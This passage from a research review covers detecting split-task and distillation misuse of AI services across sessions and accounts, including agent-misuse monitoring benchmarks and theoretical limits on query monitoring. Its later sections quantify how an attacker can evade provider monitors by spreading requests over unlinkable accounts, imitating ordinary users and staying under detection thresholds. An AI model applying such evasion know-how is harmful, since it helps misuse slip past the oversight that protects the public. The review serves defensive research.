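The pieces of a split task can have little in common. Someone who wants to sell fake concert tickets might ask about ticket security features, printing images at home, resale websites and photos for online listings. An ordinary text encoder places these questions far apart because it arranges texts by topic and wording.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, trained a small encoder to place questions from the same task close together. Each training step uses two questions from the same task as a matching pair and questions from other tasks as mismatches, much as Siamese and triplet networks do in intrusion detection. When a new query arrives, the encoder finds the past queries closest to it, and a language model classifies the group's likely goal as harmful or not. The bank of past queries covers the provider's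 whole traffic rather than a single user's history.

This test is the closest in this section to few-shot detection, because the encoder has to work on tasks it wasn't trained on. Liao and colleagues gave the encoder one question at a time and had it search for the other pieces of the same task. When they paraphrased the questions, the ten closest matches contained 65% of the other pieces on average. The same encoder found 53% before its special training, and a general encoder more than 25 times as large found 59%.

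The language model, Llama 3.1, recognised 50% of the harmful tasks when it received one retrieved question as context and 77% when it received five, the latter at a precision of 91%. With five randomly chosen pieces that actually belonged to the same task, it recognised 78%, so better retrieval alone would hardly have improved the result.

In this test, the bank contained only pieces of split tasks. Liao and colleagues also mixed the pieces with 50,000 real queries from WildChat, and the closest match still belonged to the right task 96% of the time. Accuracy fell to 77% when they added five similar questions from other tasks for each question. In the hardest version, the five encoders compared were right for 88% to 96% of questions from benign tasks but only 51% to 62% of questions from harmful ones.

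Even these figures probably overstate the method's performance, since every question had a true match in the bank. Most queries in a real log are not part of any split task, but the encoder would still return the closest neighbours of each one, and the language model would have to identify those neighbours as unrelated. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the system could combine unrelated users' questions into something that looks harmful and block honest users.

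TwinGate addresses this risk with two encoders. One has learned to group pieces of a harmful task that look different from each other. The other, an ordinary encoder, helps avoid mistaking benign users with related interests for accomplices. Sun, Li and colleagues built a dataset of 3.6 million requests with more than 8,600 harmful goals, and tested the system on goals it had not seen in training. It detected more than 76% of them with a false-alarm rate below 0.2%, without using any account data.

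That is the lowest false-alarm rate in these tests, but it could still mean up to 2,000 false alarms per million benign requests, and a provider with a million accounts receives many millions of requests. Language models split both the harmful and the benign tasks in the dataset. This sensibly kept the detector from relying on differences in writing style, but human attackers may split their tasks differently.

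### Noticing when harm begins

A detector can flag the right conversation but the wrong part of it. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, collected about 6,200 simulated transcripts of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web search. Some transcripts contain split tasks, and others contain prompt injections that arrive in a tool's output. A monitor gets credit only if its first alarm falls within the harmful stretch of a transcript, which starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal. In one 72-message example, this stretch runs from message 25, when the agent commits to sending a phishing email, to message 68, when it mails the stolen data to the attacker.

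Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor setups. The table shows the results for four of them on split tasks, with the open model Gemma 4 as the monitor and a false-alarm rate of at most 10%.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First alarm in the harmful stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation so far, for its intent | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
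| The whole conversation so far, for the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious quotes that a first step extracts from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Most misplaced alarms came too early, often at a preparatory step that did no direct harm. Allowing alarms up to four messages early raised the figures in the last column by 14 to 27 percentage points in the set-ups that Pramod and colleagues examined. Noisy labels may explain some of the remaining misplaced alarms. Language models labelled the message where harm began, and when a second model relabelled 40 transcripts, its label matched the original exactly in only 67.5% of them.

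An early alarm does little damage when a provider is searching old logs, as long as the account is harmful. It matters more when the provider blocks requests as they arrive. It also matters for few-shot detection, because somebody has to choose the example prompts. If the alarm points to a harmless preparatory step, the prototype will represent that step, and the detector will look for other users who take it.

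Reading a single message worked much better here than it did for Brown and colleagues, probably because these monitors have access to the agent's actions. An email asking employees for their passwords looks bad on its own, while a question about how such emails are written might not. Requests made through agents may therefore be easier to monitor than questions and answers, if the log includes the agent's actions.

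The benchmark covers single conversations, not account histories, and Gemma wrote all the agents' messages. Its allowed false-alarm rate of 10% is far too high for a large log. The monitors also often flagged harmful requests that the agent then refused. Even when they judged the agent's actions, most models flagged between 28% and 48% of transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. A provider might well want to know about those users, but Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because no harm followed.

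### What simulated users leave open

In all of these tests, the researchers chose how many users or conversations were harmful, so the results don't show how common split tasks are in real use. Without knowing that, a provider can't calculate how many of its alarms would be correct. Liao and colleagues point out that finding out would require providers' own logs, which the researchers didn't have.

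Simulated benign histories are also simpler than real ones. Researchers assemble them from quiz questions, public chats or model-written tasks, usually with one purpose per history or none. A real account may belong to a family, a security firm with 200 employees, or an app that sends thousands of customers' questions through one access key. The combined requests from such an account could cover almost any list of suspicious capabilities. Real histories would also include people whose work changes gradually, such as a student who becomes a penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems to test their security). These accounts matter most for a detector's false-alarm rate, but it is hard to guess how often the detector would flag them.

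Finally, Brown and colleagues, like Isak and Dressman, assume that the provider can trace all of an attacker's requests to one user. Brown and colleagues argue that switching accounts takes money and effort, and may itself look unusual. That is reasonable, but the campaign in this report's main example already uses at least five accounts. If its task has five parts and each account asks about one of them, each capability record shows only one part, and a detector that judges users separately has little evidence to use. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, found that stateful defences break down when attackers can use accounts that the provider cannot link. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tries to recover the links by clustering transcripts from many accounts.

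## What theory says can be detected from queries

Episodic training prepares a detector for a new attack only if the attack resembles those in its practice tasks. Even a perfectly trained detector can't find a campaign whose requests look exactly like those of ordinary users. Mathematical results make both limits precise and give rough figures for how many examples a detector needs, how long detection takes and how much a campaign can hide. Real logs violate many of the assumptions behind these figures.

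### New attacks must come from the same source as old ones

The theory of meta-learning, or learning from practice tasks, still rests largely on the model in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000). There, a task is a probability distribution P over labelled examples, such as requests from one misuse campaign mixed with benign ones. An environment is a probability distribution Q over tasks. Training data come from drawing n tasks from Q and then m labelled examples from each task.

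An encoder determines which classifiers a detector can later build on it. If H is this set of classifiers, Baxter measures its quality as

er_Q(H) = the average, over tasks P drawn from Q, of the lowest error that any classifier in H achieves on P.

Baxter proved that with enough tasks and examples, er_Q(H) is very unlikely to be more than slightly higher than the same average measured on the training data. The guarantee covers new tasks only if they also come from Q. Cao, Law and Fidler (2019) make the same assumption for prototypical networks in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning*, and call it critical. Recent work, such as *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (2026), still describes the theory in terms of drawing tasks and then examples.

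For a margin of ten percentage points with 95% confidence, Baxter's theorem requires at least 130,000 tasks with 6,400 examples each. These numbers cover the worst case, and far fewer can be enough in practice. Baxter mentions an experiment in which a distance measure learned from 400 Japanese characters worked on 2,600 others. But all the characters belonged to one writing system, and nobody had designed the new ones to be misread.

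### Why an inventive adversary breaks the assumption

An adversary can cause trouble even without leaving the environment. Baxter points out that a low average error still allows a very high error on some tasks. If the average error on tasks from Q is 5%, at most 10% of them can have an error of 50% or more (5% divided by 50%). A provider would rarely meet one of these tasks if campaigns arose at random, but an attacker who tries approaches until one works would need only about ten tries if the share is 10%.

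An attacker can also invent something outside Q. *Transfer Meta-Learning* (2020) treats this as a separate problem, where the new task comes from a different environment than the training tasks. *Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar, 2021) studies it for MAML, which adapts a model's parameters to each new task. It shows that, after adaptation, the error on a new task differs from the average error on the training tasks by at most an amount that grows with the total variation distance between the tasks' distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

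Fallah and colleagues' limit does not depend on k, the number of labelled examples of the new task. More examples may still help in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will make up for unsuitable training tasks. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so a very different attack may still be easy to learn. The proof also assumes a simple, bowl-shaped loss function, which neural networks don't have.

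Liu (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, derived a bound that separates the mismatch from ordinary shortages of data:

gap between training error and new-task error ≤ √(2σ² · D(τ‖μ)) + terms that normally shrink with more tasks and examples.

Here τ is the distribution of the training tasks' data, μ is that of the new tasks' data, and D is their relative entropy, another measure of how much two distributions differ. For errors measured from 0 to 1, σ can be set to 0.5. A mismatch of D = 0.1 then adds 0.22 (22 percentage points) to the bound, no matter how many past campaigns the provider has recorded.

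Liu also found that adding many training tasks with little relation to the target brings limited benefit, which is a reason to doubt that thousands of generic jailbreaks could replace a library of past campaigns. Fallah and colleagues' analysis suggests giving more weight to training tasks that resemble the new one. A provider could do so after reading the first five accounts, but would have to retrain the encoder.

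A detector that catches known attacks can miss most new ones. *SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) simulated groups of up to 10,000 scripted users that together map out a web service, with only three requests per user. One detector learned from benign traffic and two attack strategies. It caught those two strategies every time and raised no false alarms in 160 benign runs, but caught only 3% of the runs with five new strategies. Unlike a few-shot detector, it received no examples of the new strategies.

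### What k examples buy

If new classes do come from the same source, a few examples go a long way. Suppose the embeddings of a campaign's accounts vary around their true centre with variance σ² in some direction. The prototype, which averages k independent examples, has variance σ²/k in that direction. A further account from the campaign also varies around the centre, so the difference between that account and the prototype has variance

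σ² + σ²/k = σ²(1 + 1/k).

| Examples (k) | Variance of the prototype | Variance of the difference between a new account and the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | 2σ² |
| 5 | 0.2σ² | 1.2σ² |
| 20 | 0.05σ² | 1.05σ² |
| 100 | 0.01σ² | 1.01σ² |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the first five examples of a class. Cao and colleagues derived a minimum accuracy for prototypical networks, assuming that every class follows a normal distribution with the same spread. This minimum depends on the number of examples per class, k, only through the factor 1 + 1/k, so it soon levels off as k grows. They also found that, in tests with one example per class, an encoder trained with ten examples per class was nine percentage points less accurate than an encoder trained with one.

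The 1/k rule requires independent examples. If every pair of known accounts has correlation r, for instance because one script wrote some of their prompts, the prototype's variance is σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. With five accounts and r = 0.5, this is 0.6σ² instead of 0.2σ², which is higher than the variance from two independent accounts (0.5σ²).

Averaging more examples also doesn't help if the known accounts are all among the campaign's careless ones.

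### The most distinctive group of ordinary users

The results so far concern how well a detector learns what a campaign looks like. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, examines how much there is to detect in the queries. The paper is about distillation, or training one model on another's answers. An attacker spreads the queries over many accounts that the provider can't link through network, payment or device data, so the provider can only look for groups of accounts whose queries are jointly unusual.

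Ordinary users form such groups too, for instance through shared homework or templates, which Khilar calls benign coordination. If a detector gives every group a score and α is the acceptable share of weeks with a false alarm, the benign-coordination barrier is

B_α(A) = the score that the highest-scoring benign group stays at or below in a share 1 − α of weeks, among A accounts.

The detector finds a campaign with score ψ exactly when ψ exceeds the barrier B_α(A). For example, if the top benign group scores 8 or less in 99% of weeks, a provider that accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks will miss a campaign that scores 7, even if the campaign outranks almost every other group that week. Khilar concedes that this nearly restates the definition of an alarm threshold. The result is useful in practice because a provider can measure the barrier on benign traffic before seeing any campaign.

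More benign groups should raise the detection threshold. If a week has ν independent groups on average, a campaign must outrank all but a share of about α/ν of them. With 50 groups and α = 1%, that share is one in 5,000. However, in Khilar's own data, the threshold for the main detection score stayed flat as the number of accounts grew, which contradicts this model.

Khilar's monitor has no examples of the campaign, so every unusual group makes the campaign harder to pick out. A few-shot detector could instead score groups by their similarity to the five known accounts. In a search for the industrial software campaign, engineers who maintain that software would still make detection much harder, but a class doing algebra homework would have little effect. The barrier would probably be lower, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

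### Benign groups that match the campaign exactly

Suppose a benign group whose queries follow the same probability distribution as the campaign's appears in a share π of ordinary weeks, independently of the other traffic. Khilar shows that any detector with a false-alarm rate of at most α then has

detection rate ≤ α/π.

With π = 10%, the group appears in 100 of 1,000 benign weeks. A false-alarm rate of 1% allows ten alarms in those 1,000 weeks. Even if all ten fall in weeks with the group, the detector flags the group only 10% of the time. It must flag the campaign at the same rate, because the campaign's queries look the same as the group's.

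If the matching group appears in half of all weeks, the limit falls to 2%. If it appears in 1% of weeks or fewer, the formula sets no limit. A provider could then catch the campaign by also flagging the rare benign group that resembles it.

The limit also applies to few-shot detectors, however many examples they have. It may apply most directly to relays, which are resellers that pass many real users' requests through accounts they control, because those requests do come from ordinary users. Khilar cautions that a relay's account might still differ from an ordinary user's account, for example by mixing many users' conversations.

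When the match is only approximate, total variation distance gives the limit. Tavakkoli and colleagues state it for a test in which attacks and benign traffic are equally common:

best possible accuracy = ½(1 + TV).

When the total variation distance (TV) is 0, no detector does better than random guessing. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) uses an equivalent rule for hidden radio messages: the false-alarm rate and miss rate of the best test add up to 1 − TV. The detection rate can therefore exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV. If TV = 0.2 and the provider accepts a 1% false-alarm rate, it can catch at most 21% of campaigns.

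### A small difference takes time to detect

TV refers to all the evidence collected so far, and it usually grows as more weeks pass. Khilar uses a classic result on sequential tests, which add up evidence until it is strong enough for an alarm. If P₁ is the distribution of weekly scores with a campaign and P₀ the distribution without one, the best such test needs on average about

ln(1/α) / D(P₁‖P₀) weeks.

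D is the average evidence per week, measured on a logarithmic scale. With D = 0.5, a typical week multiplies the odds that a campaign is present by e^0.5, or about 1.65. A false-alarm rate of 1% requires a total factor of about 100, which takes a little over nine weeks to reach.

| Evidence per week (D) | Weeks at α = 1% | Weeks at α = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 92 |
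| 0.01 | 461 | 921 |

Cutting false alarms by a factor of 100 only doubles the time to detection, which helps a provider with a million accounts. An attacker can delay detection by imitating ordinary users more closely, but can't prevent it as long as some difference remains and the campaign continues. However, an attacker who needs only a few dozen answers about industrial software could finish in a week. The provider also has to keep evidence for longer than the usual 30 days. It could delete the prompts and keep the weekly scores, but then it couldn't recalculate the scores with a better detector.

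The formula assumes the provider knows both distributions. Khilar's practical version replaces P₁ with a comparison to past benign weeks, which limits how much evidence one week can add. With 320 past observation windows, a week adds at most 2.24 of the 4.6 units needed to trigger an alarm at α = 1%, so even a blatant campaign takes about three weeks to detect.

### The square-root law

An attacker may ask how many useful queries a campaign can send without being noticed. Let p be the share of benign queries that fall in the region the attacker cares about, such as maths problems. In the chat data that Khilar studied, p was 1.48%. The campaign that is hardest to detect copies real users' prompts and only raises the share of useful ones from p to c. Each query then gives the provider evidence of

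d(c‖p) = c · ln(c/p) + (1 − c) · ln((1 − c)/(1 − p)).

If half of the campaign's queries are useful, d is 1.42 and an ideal monitor needs three or four queries to reach α = 1%. If 2.96% are useful, which is twice the benign share, d is 0.0058 and the monitor needs about 790. Both figures are for a monitor that is given the exact value of p and the accounts to watch.

To stay hidden over n queries, the attacker has to keep the total evidence below ln(1/α). For small increases, this allows about

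√(2p(1 − p) · n · ln(1/α))

useful queries beyond the pn that ordinary users would send. Khilar works this out for 1,640 queries a week over twelve weeks, or n = 19,680. Ordinary users would send about 291 useful queries. The hidden extra is √(2 × 0.0148 × 0.9852 × 19,680 × 4.605), or about 51. This is roughly three times the standard deviation of 17 by which the number of useful queries would vary by chance. Chance variation grows with the square root of n, and so does the amount that it can hide.

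The law comes from research on steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking files. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, proved the law for files in which neighbouring elements depend on each other, so dependence between successive queries doesn't necessarily invalidate it. They also note that someone who can imitate ordinary files perfectly can hide a message whose length grows in proportion to n. A relay might be able to imitate ordinary queries that well.

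The law is less dependable when the observer doesn't know what normal looks like. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (He, Yan and Zhou, 2016) describes earlier work in which a radio observer was unsure of the background noise, so the sender could hide a constant rate of information and the total grew in proportion to n. The same could happen with model use. If the provider can't rule out that the share of benign queries about maths has risen by 0.3 percentage points, an attacker can indefinitely add useful queries that make up 0.3% of traffic.

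| Queries sent | Useful queries expected anyway | Hidden extra, benign share known exactly | Hidden extra, benign share uncertain by 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19,680 | 291 | 51 | 59 |
| 78,720 | 1,165 | 103 | 236 |
| 1,968,000 | 29,126 | 514 | 5,904 |

An observer can detect more when it can account for ordinary variation. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an observer that subtracts everything it can predict about the public signal before testing for a hidden one. The amount a sender can hide still grows with √n, but it is proportional to the variance left after the subtraction, so halving that variance halves the amount. A provider might get a similar benefit from knowing school terms and model release dates.

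The attacker also gets the 291 ordinary useful queries, for a total of about 342. That is very few for distillation, which typically takes thousands of answers, but it could be enough for someone planning a break-in. The square-root law is therefore more reassuring about distillation than about misuse that needs only a few good answers.

### Hiding among similar accounts

The 51 queries assume a monitor that knows which accounts to watch. If it doesn't, an attacker can make each account look like an ordinary user who is interested in the useful topic. Only the number of such accounts then reveals the campaign. If they make up a share q of A benign accounts, Khilar shows that the attacker can hide about

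√(2Aq · ln(1/α) / (w(1 − q)))

accounts for w weeks. With q = 0.25%, 100,000 accounts and twelve weeks, the limit is about 14 accounts among 250 real ones.

For the provider with a million accounts in the earlier example, the limit would be about 44 accounts among 2,500. The campaign of 100 accounts exceeds this, and in theory the provider would notice the excess after two or three weeks. But it would not know which accounts were responsible. If it flagged all 2,600, fewer than 4% of the alarms would be correct. A 4% rise in ordinary interest, perhaps before an exam, would also look like the campaign.

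### Assumptions that real logs violate

Weeks aren't independent, because a school term or a popular new product affects many weeks in a row, so each additional week provides less new evidence. If the weekly scores follow a bell curve and each has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, detection takes three times as long, about 28 weeks instead of nine. The benign distribution also changes over time. In Khilar's experiments, thresholds from early weeks should have raised false alarms in 1% of later weeks, but they raised them in 12%.

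The formulas also depend on which features the detector uses. An attacker who matches the embeddings of ordinary prompts defeats a detector that uses only embeddings, but the attacker's queries may still differ in timing, spelling or order. Law matching rules out detection only if it covers every feature the provider could record. Khilar tested two closely related text encoders and no timing or style features, so the limits on detection may be looser in practice than those results suggest.

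On the other hand, the detection-time formula assumes that the provider knows the campaign's distribution completely, while five examples give only a rough estimate of it. Few-shot learning can improve that estimate and so use more of the evidence in the log, but it can't add evidence. If campaign and benign traffic have the same distribution, the log contains no evidence that distinguishes them.

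### What changes when metadata links accounts

Some of the limits hold only when the provider uses queries alone. A shared payment card or device may distinguish a campaign from ordinary users even when its prompts match theirs.

| Limit | If metadata reliably links the campaign's accounts |
|---|---|
| New attacks must resemble the training tasks | Remains for the encoder, but matters less because the provider can find accounts without it |
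| Benign-coordination barrier | Mostly disappears, because the provider needn't find the group by its queries |
| Law matching (α/π) | Disappears, unless benign groups share the same kind of links |
| Detection time | Becomes shorter, because the links add evidence |
| About 51 extra useful queries | Remains, because it already assumes that the provider knows which accounts to watch |
| About 14 hidden accounts | **Disappears** |

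Even partial links between accounts can help, because the provider can use the linked accounts as labelled examples and search for others whose queries vary in the same way. This search is close to the original few-shot problem and would let the provider combine metadata with prompts.

But attackers can use separate cards, devices and network addresses, and innocent people can share them. Links show only that accounts are connected, so 100 accounts that share a payment card and ask detailed questions about industrial software might belong to an attacker or to the company that makes the software. Tavakkoli and colleagues suggest that when observed behaviour isn't enough, a service can require stronger authorisation, disclose less or accept some leakage. For an AI provider, this could mean verifying customers' identities before it answers such questions.

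## Tests on real chat logs with simulated campaigns

Whether a campaign stands out depends on what ordinary users do, so measuring it requires real traffic. Several studies from 2026 add simulated campaigns to recorded queries. They simulate distillation rather than hacking or other harmful use. Two start from a few known accounts and search for the rest of the campaign, which is what a provider that has found five accounts wants to do.

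### The study that is still missing

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run an episodic few-shot detector on model-access logs. Besides the prompt classifiers described earlier, two papers come close. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) looks for attacks in records of AI agents' calls to outside tools, and likens this problem to network intrusion detection. It uses different tasks for training and testing, much as few-shot studies use different classes, but it compares conventional classifiers.

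Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, generated an artificial log because labelled public logs are lacking. A simulator created honest customers and coordinated campaigns, and recorded features of each session such as timing, token counts, refusals and shared network addresses. A conventional classifier built from many decision trees then learned to recognise eight kinds of misuse. It caught 99.3% of the misuse sessions at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would be far too high for a large log. Lee calls this an optimistic ceiling, because simulated data are cleaner than real data.

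The classifier did much worse on some kinds of misuse than on others. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.88 for jailbreaks and 0.79 for distillation, but 0.25 for harmful use such as malware and 0.01 for the misuse of agents. Lee suggests that the weak classes had too few examples or that the features didn't capture them. Few-shot methods are supposed to solve the first problem, but Lee didn't test one.

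The simulator also produces the labels a real safety team would have, which arrive late, contain mistakes and miss many attackers. On the same scale, the classifier scored 0.993 against the true labels and 0.313 against these. A provider that tested a few-shot detector on its own logs would have the same problem, because any campaign accounts the detector found that nobody had caught before would count as false alarms.

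### Comparing a window of queries with past traffic

A single distillation query usually looks harmless, but a thousand of them may change the overall mix of topics. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) therefore judge 1,500 queries at a time, which may come from one account or many. Their detector turns each query into an embedding and compares the whole set with past benign queries.

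The comparison uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a similarity score k(x, y), which is close to 1 for nearly identical embeddings and close to 0 for very different ones. For a window X and a batch of benign queries Y,

MMD²(X, Y) = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y).

The first average covers pairs of different queries within X, the second covers such pairs within Y, and the third covers pairs with one query from each. If X and Y come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.30 between two benign queries, 0.50 between two distillation queries, and 0.25 between a benign query and a distillation query. A window of only distillation queries then scores 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30.

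Liu and colleagues set the threshold using only benign data. They compared 1,000 pairs of benign batches and chose the score that 95% of the pairs stayed below. The measured false-alarm rate was 0.3%, rather than the expected 5%. This is probably because the detector averages each window's score over 20 benign batches, while each calibration score comes from a single comparison and so varies more. When they compared each window with only one benign batch, the false-alarm rate was 5.3%.

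They tested the detector on 14 combinations of attack and ordinary queries, and compared it with older methods they had adapted to the same windows. The table gives results for MMD and three of these methods, one of which uses the Mahalanobis distance from the benign average.

| Detector | False alarms | Windows caught, 5% hostile | 10% hostile | 25% hostile | 100% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
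| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Detection drops quickly as the hostile share falls, because the score depends on the square of that share. MMD² is the squared distance between the average positions of two batches. If a tenth of the window is hostile, its average moves a tenth of the way towards the attack, and the squared distance is a hundredth of its full value. In the example above, the expected score is 0.003 at a share of 10% and 0.00075 at 5%. Chance variation in the score shrinks roughly in proportion to the size of the window, so halving the share requires a window about four times as large. In a test on five of the combinations, Liu and colleagues found that detection at a 5% share rose from 1.2% with 100 queries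 per window to 74.4% with 1,500. By the same reasoning, a share of 0.5% would need about 150,000 queries per window.

In 13 of the 14 combinations, the ordinary queries came from a collection of task texts, such as film reviews or quiz questions, rather than chatbot conversations, so the results are less realistic than they appear from the headline figures. In the remaining combination, the ordinary traffic was real medical questions to ChatGPT and the attack was generated medical questions. The detector caught 47% of those windows at a 5% attack share and all of them at 10%, with no false alarms. The hardest combination mixed sentences from Wikipedia with quiz questions, and the detector caught 4% of windows at a 5% share and 51% at 10%.

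An alarm also flags a whole window of 1,500 queries rather than a particular account. A provider with ten million queries a day would fill about 6,700 windows. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, it would get about 20 false alarms a day, and each would require a search through the window.

### What happened to PRADA and SEAT

PRADA and SEAT were built to catch people who copy image classifiers, and they were nearly perfect at it. PRADA checks whether the distances between an account's queries follow a bell curve, as they tend to in ordinary use. SEAT counts pairs of unusually similar queries. In their original tests, PRADA caught every attack and raised almost no false alarms, and SEAT flagged fewer than 0.05% of benign accounts.

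Liu and colleagues first ran PRADA and SEAT on text with their original rules, and neither did better than guessing. PRADA flagged 51.6% of benign users and 49.0% of attackers, while SEAT flagged 14.3% of benign users and 15.0% of attackers.

Part of the trouble was that the old rules detected deviations in only one direction. SEAT raises an alarm when there are too many similar pairs, but a text attacker may send too few. When Liu and colleagues let it raise an alarm in either case, its average detection rate rose from 33.9% to 78.2%, though its false-alarm rate also rose from 7% to 13%. Few-shot intrusion detectors could have the same problem with model-access logs, since a high score on network traffic may depend on a regularity that conversations don't have. Finding out would require testing them on those logs.

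### Finding accounts that move together

Khilar, whose paper sets out the limits on query monitoring, also built a monitor and tested it on the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat. Khilar treated each scrambled network address as an account and looked at one week at a time. Each test replaced 50 of the week's accounts with 50 colluding ones, which together sent about 1,640 queries. Each colluder sent about as many queries as a typical user, so its volume didn't reveal it.

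The monitor works in four steps:

1. It turns each account's queries into embeddings and summarises them in a list of numbers, a kind of topic fingerprint. Queries on similar topics reinforce each other in the fingerprint, and unrelated ones largely cancel out.
2. It compares the fingerprint with all benign traffic from the four preceding weeks. What remains is the account's deviation from normal use.
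3. It builds a matrix with an entry for every pair of accounts, which is large if the two deviate in the same direction. The strongest pattern in this matrix, its top eigenvector, gives each account a weight. The smallest set of accounts that carries half the weight becomes the suspected group.
4. It scores the group by how much more concentrated its queries are on a broad scale than on a fine one. A group that sends many different maths problems scores high, while one that sends copies of the same template does not.

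The third step can go wrong because the matrix also compares each account with itself. Suppose an innocent student who asks only about chemistry deviates from normal use by (0, 6), and three colluders deviate by (2, 0) each. The student's entry for comparison with itself is 6 × 6 = 36. Each entry among the colluders is 2 × 2 = 4, and the three-by-three block of these entries has a combined strength of 12. The strongest pattern therefore corresponds to the student instead of the colluders.

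Khilar's solution, called hollowing, scales every deviation to length 1 and deletes each account's comparison with itself. The student then has a strength of 0 and the colluders have 2, so the monitor picks the colluders. The hollowed version also subtracts the week's average deviation, which removes changes that affect everybody.

### Thresholds from whole past weeks

Khilar sets the alarm threshold by running the same monitor on whole past weeks, each compared with the month before it. Using whole weeks keeps together benign groups that should not trigger an alarm, such as 30 students working on the same assignment. The simpler method of assembling artificial weeks from accounts drawn at random from past traffic would scatter those students over many weeks, and the threshold would then be too low for the next class with an assignment. In a simulation with strong benign groups, thresholds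 from random draws gave false alarms in 31% of windows for one detector and 100% for another. With thresholds from whole past windows, the rate was 0.6%.

Even whole weeks of logs were not enough for some detectors. The table shows the share of campaigns caught over 24 weeks. Thresholds were set using the eight weeks before each test, with a target of 1% false alarms. The second column shows Khilar's monitor before hollowing, and the third shows the MMD test of Liu and colleagues, as Khilar implemented it.

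| Prompts sent by the 50 accounts | Khilar's monitor | MMD test | Monitor that judges each account alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated maths problems | 93% | 60% | 1% or less |
| Generated programming tasks | 62% | 32% | 0% |
| Generated instructions on many topics | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Real prompts on one narrow topic | 12% | 27% | 0% |
| Random real prompts | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| False alarms | 0.7% | 11.6% | 5.3% |

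The MMD test's false-alarm rate was 0.3% in its original evaluation and 11.6% here, even though the target here was stricter. In the original evaluation, the benign windows and the reference batches were random samples from the same collection, so they differed only by chance. In real traffic, people ask about new things from week to week, the number of active users changes, and some weeks contain a few users more extreme than any before. MMD responds to any change in the mix of queries, so an unusual but innocent week can trigger a false alarm.

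Khilar's score is less sensitive to this because it depends on the ratio of two concentrations within one group. If the group's concentration is 6 on the broad scale and 2 on the fine scale, the score is ln(6/2), or 1.10. If a change in traffic raises both concentrations by 50%, the score stays at 1.10.

Across all possible thresholds, the MMD test ranked weeks with a maths campaign above benign weeks slightly more reliably than Khilar's monitor did (AUC 0.94 against 0.88). But when Khilar set each threshold in hindsight to give exactly 1% false alarms, the MMD test caught 58% of these campaigns and Khilar's monitor caught 80%.

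The fourth row of the table is the most relevant to the industrial software campaign, because fifty accounts that send real users' prompts on one narrow subject are fairly similar to a group that asks about one product. Khilar's monitor caught these accounts in only 12% of weeks. The campaigns that were easy to detect used prompts from a dataset that ordinary users' prompts seldom resemble.

### Seventeen weeks that nobody had looked at

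Khilar chose hollowing and several other settings after seeing results on those 24 weeks, which tends to make results look better than they are. As a check, Khilar froze the whole system, wrote down 13 predictions and ran the system once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. The thresholds came from the 31 weeks before those 17.

| Version of the monitor | Maths campaigns caught | False alarms |
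|---|---|---|
| Original | 86% | 1.8% |
| Hollowed | 100% | 1.9% |
| Hollowed, scoring up to 20 groups | 97% | 1.9% |

The false-alarm rate was about twice the 1% target, and Khilar advises providers to plan for that. With a different text encoder, the three versions caught 86%, 100% and 100%, with a false-alarm rate of at most 1.3%. Random real prompts still went undetected. This test did not include the single-account monitors, which had caught almost nothing in the earlier weeks.

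Seventeen weeks is a small sample. Khilar ran many tests within each week, but these are not independent because they share the same traffic. Even if a monitor catches a campaign in all of 17 independent weeks, its true detection rate could be as low as 84%. Two or three of the weeks produced all the false alarms.

Ordinary users had also become more coordinated. Khilar compared the strongest pattern in the hollowed matrix with the strongest one after shuffling queries among accounts. The real pattern was 1.14 times as strong as the shuffled one in the earlier weeks and 2.22 times as strong in the later ones. A provider would therefore have to keep measuring coordination among ordinary users on its own traffic.

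### Test scripts and other innocent groups

The monitor detects groups of accounts that share an unusual topic, whatever their purpose. Khilar had expected it to respond to something specific about generated training data, but it caught campaigns of human-written maths questions more often than generated ones (94% against 79% of weeks in that comparison).

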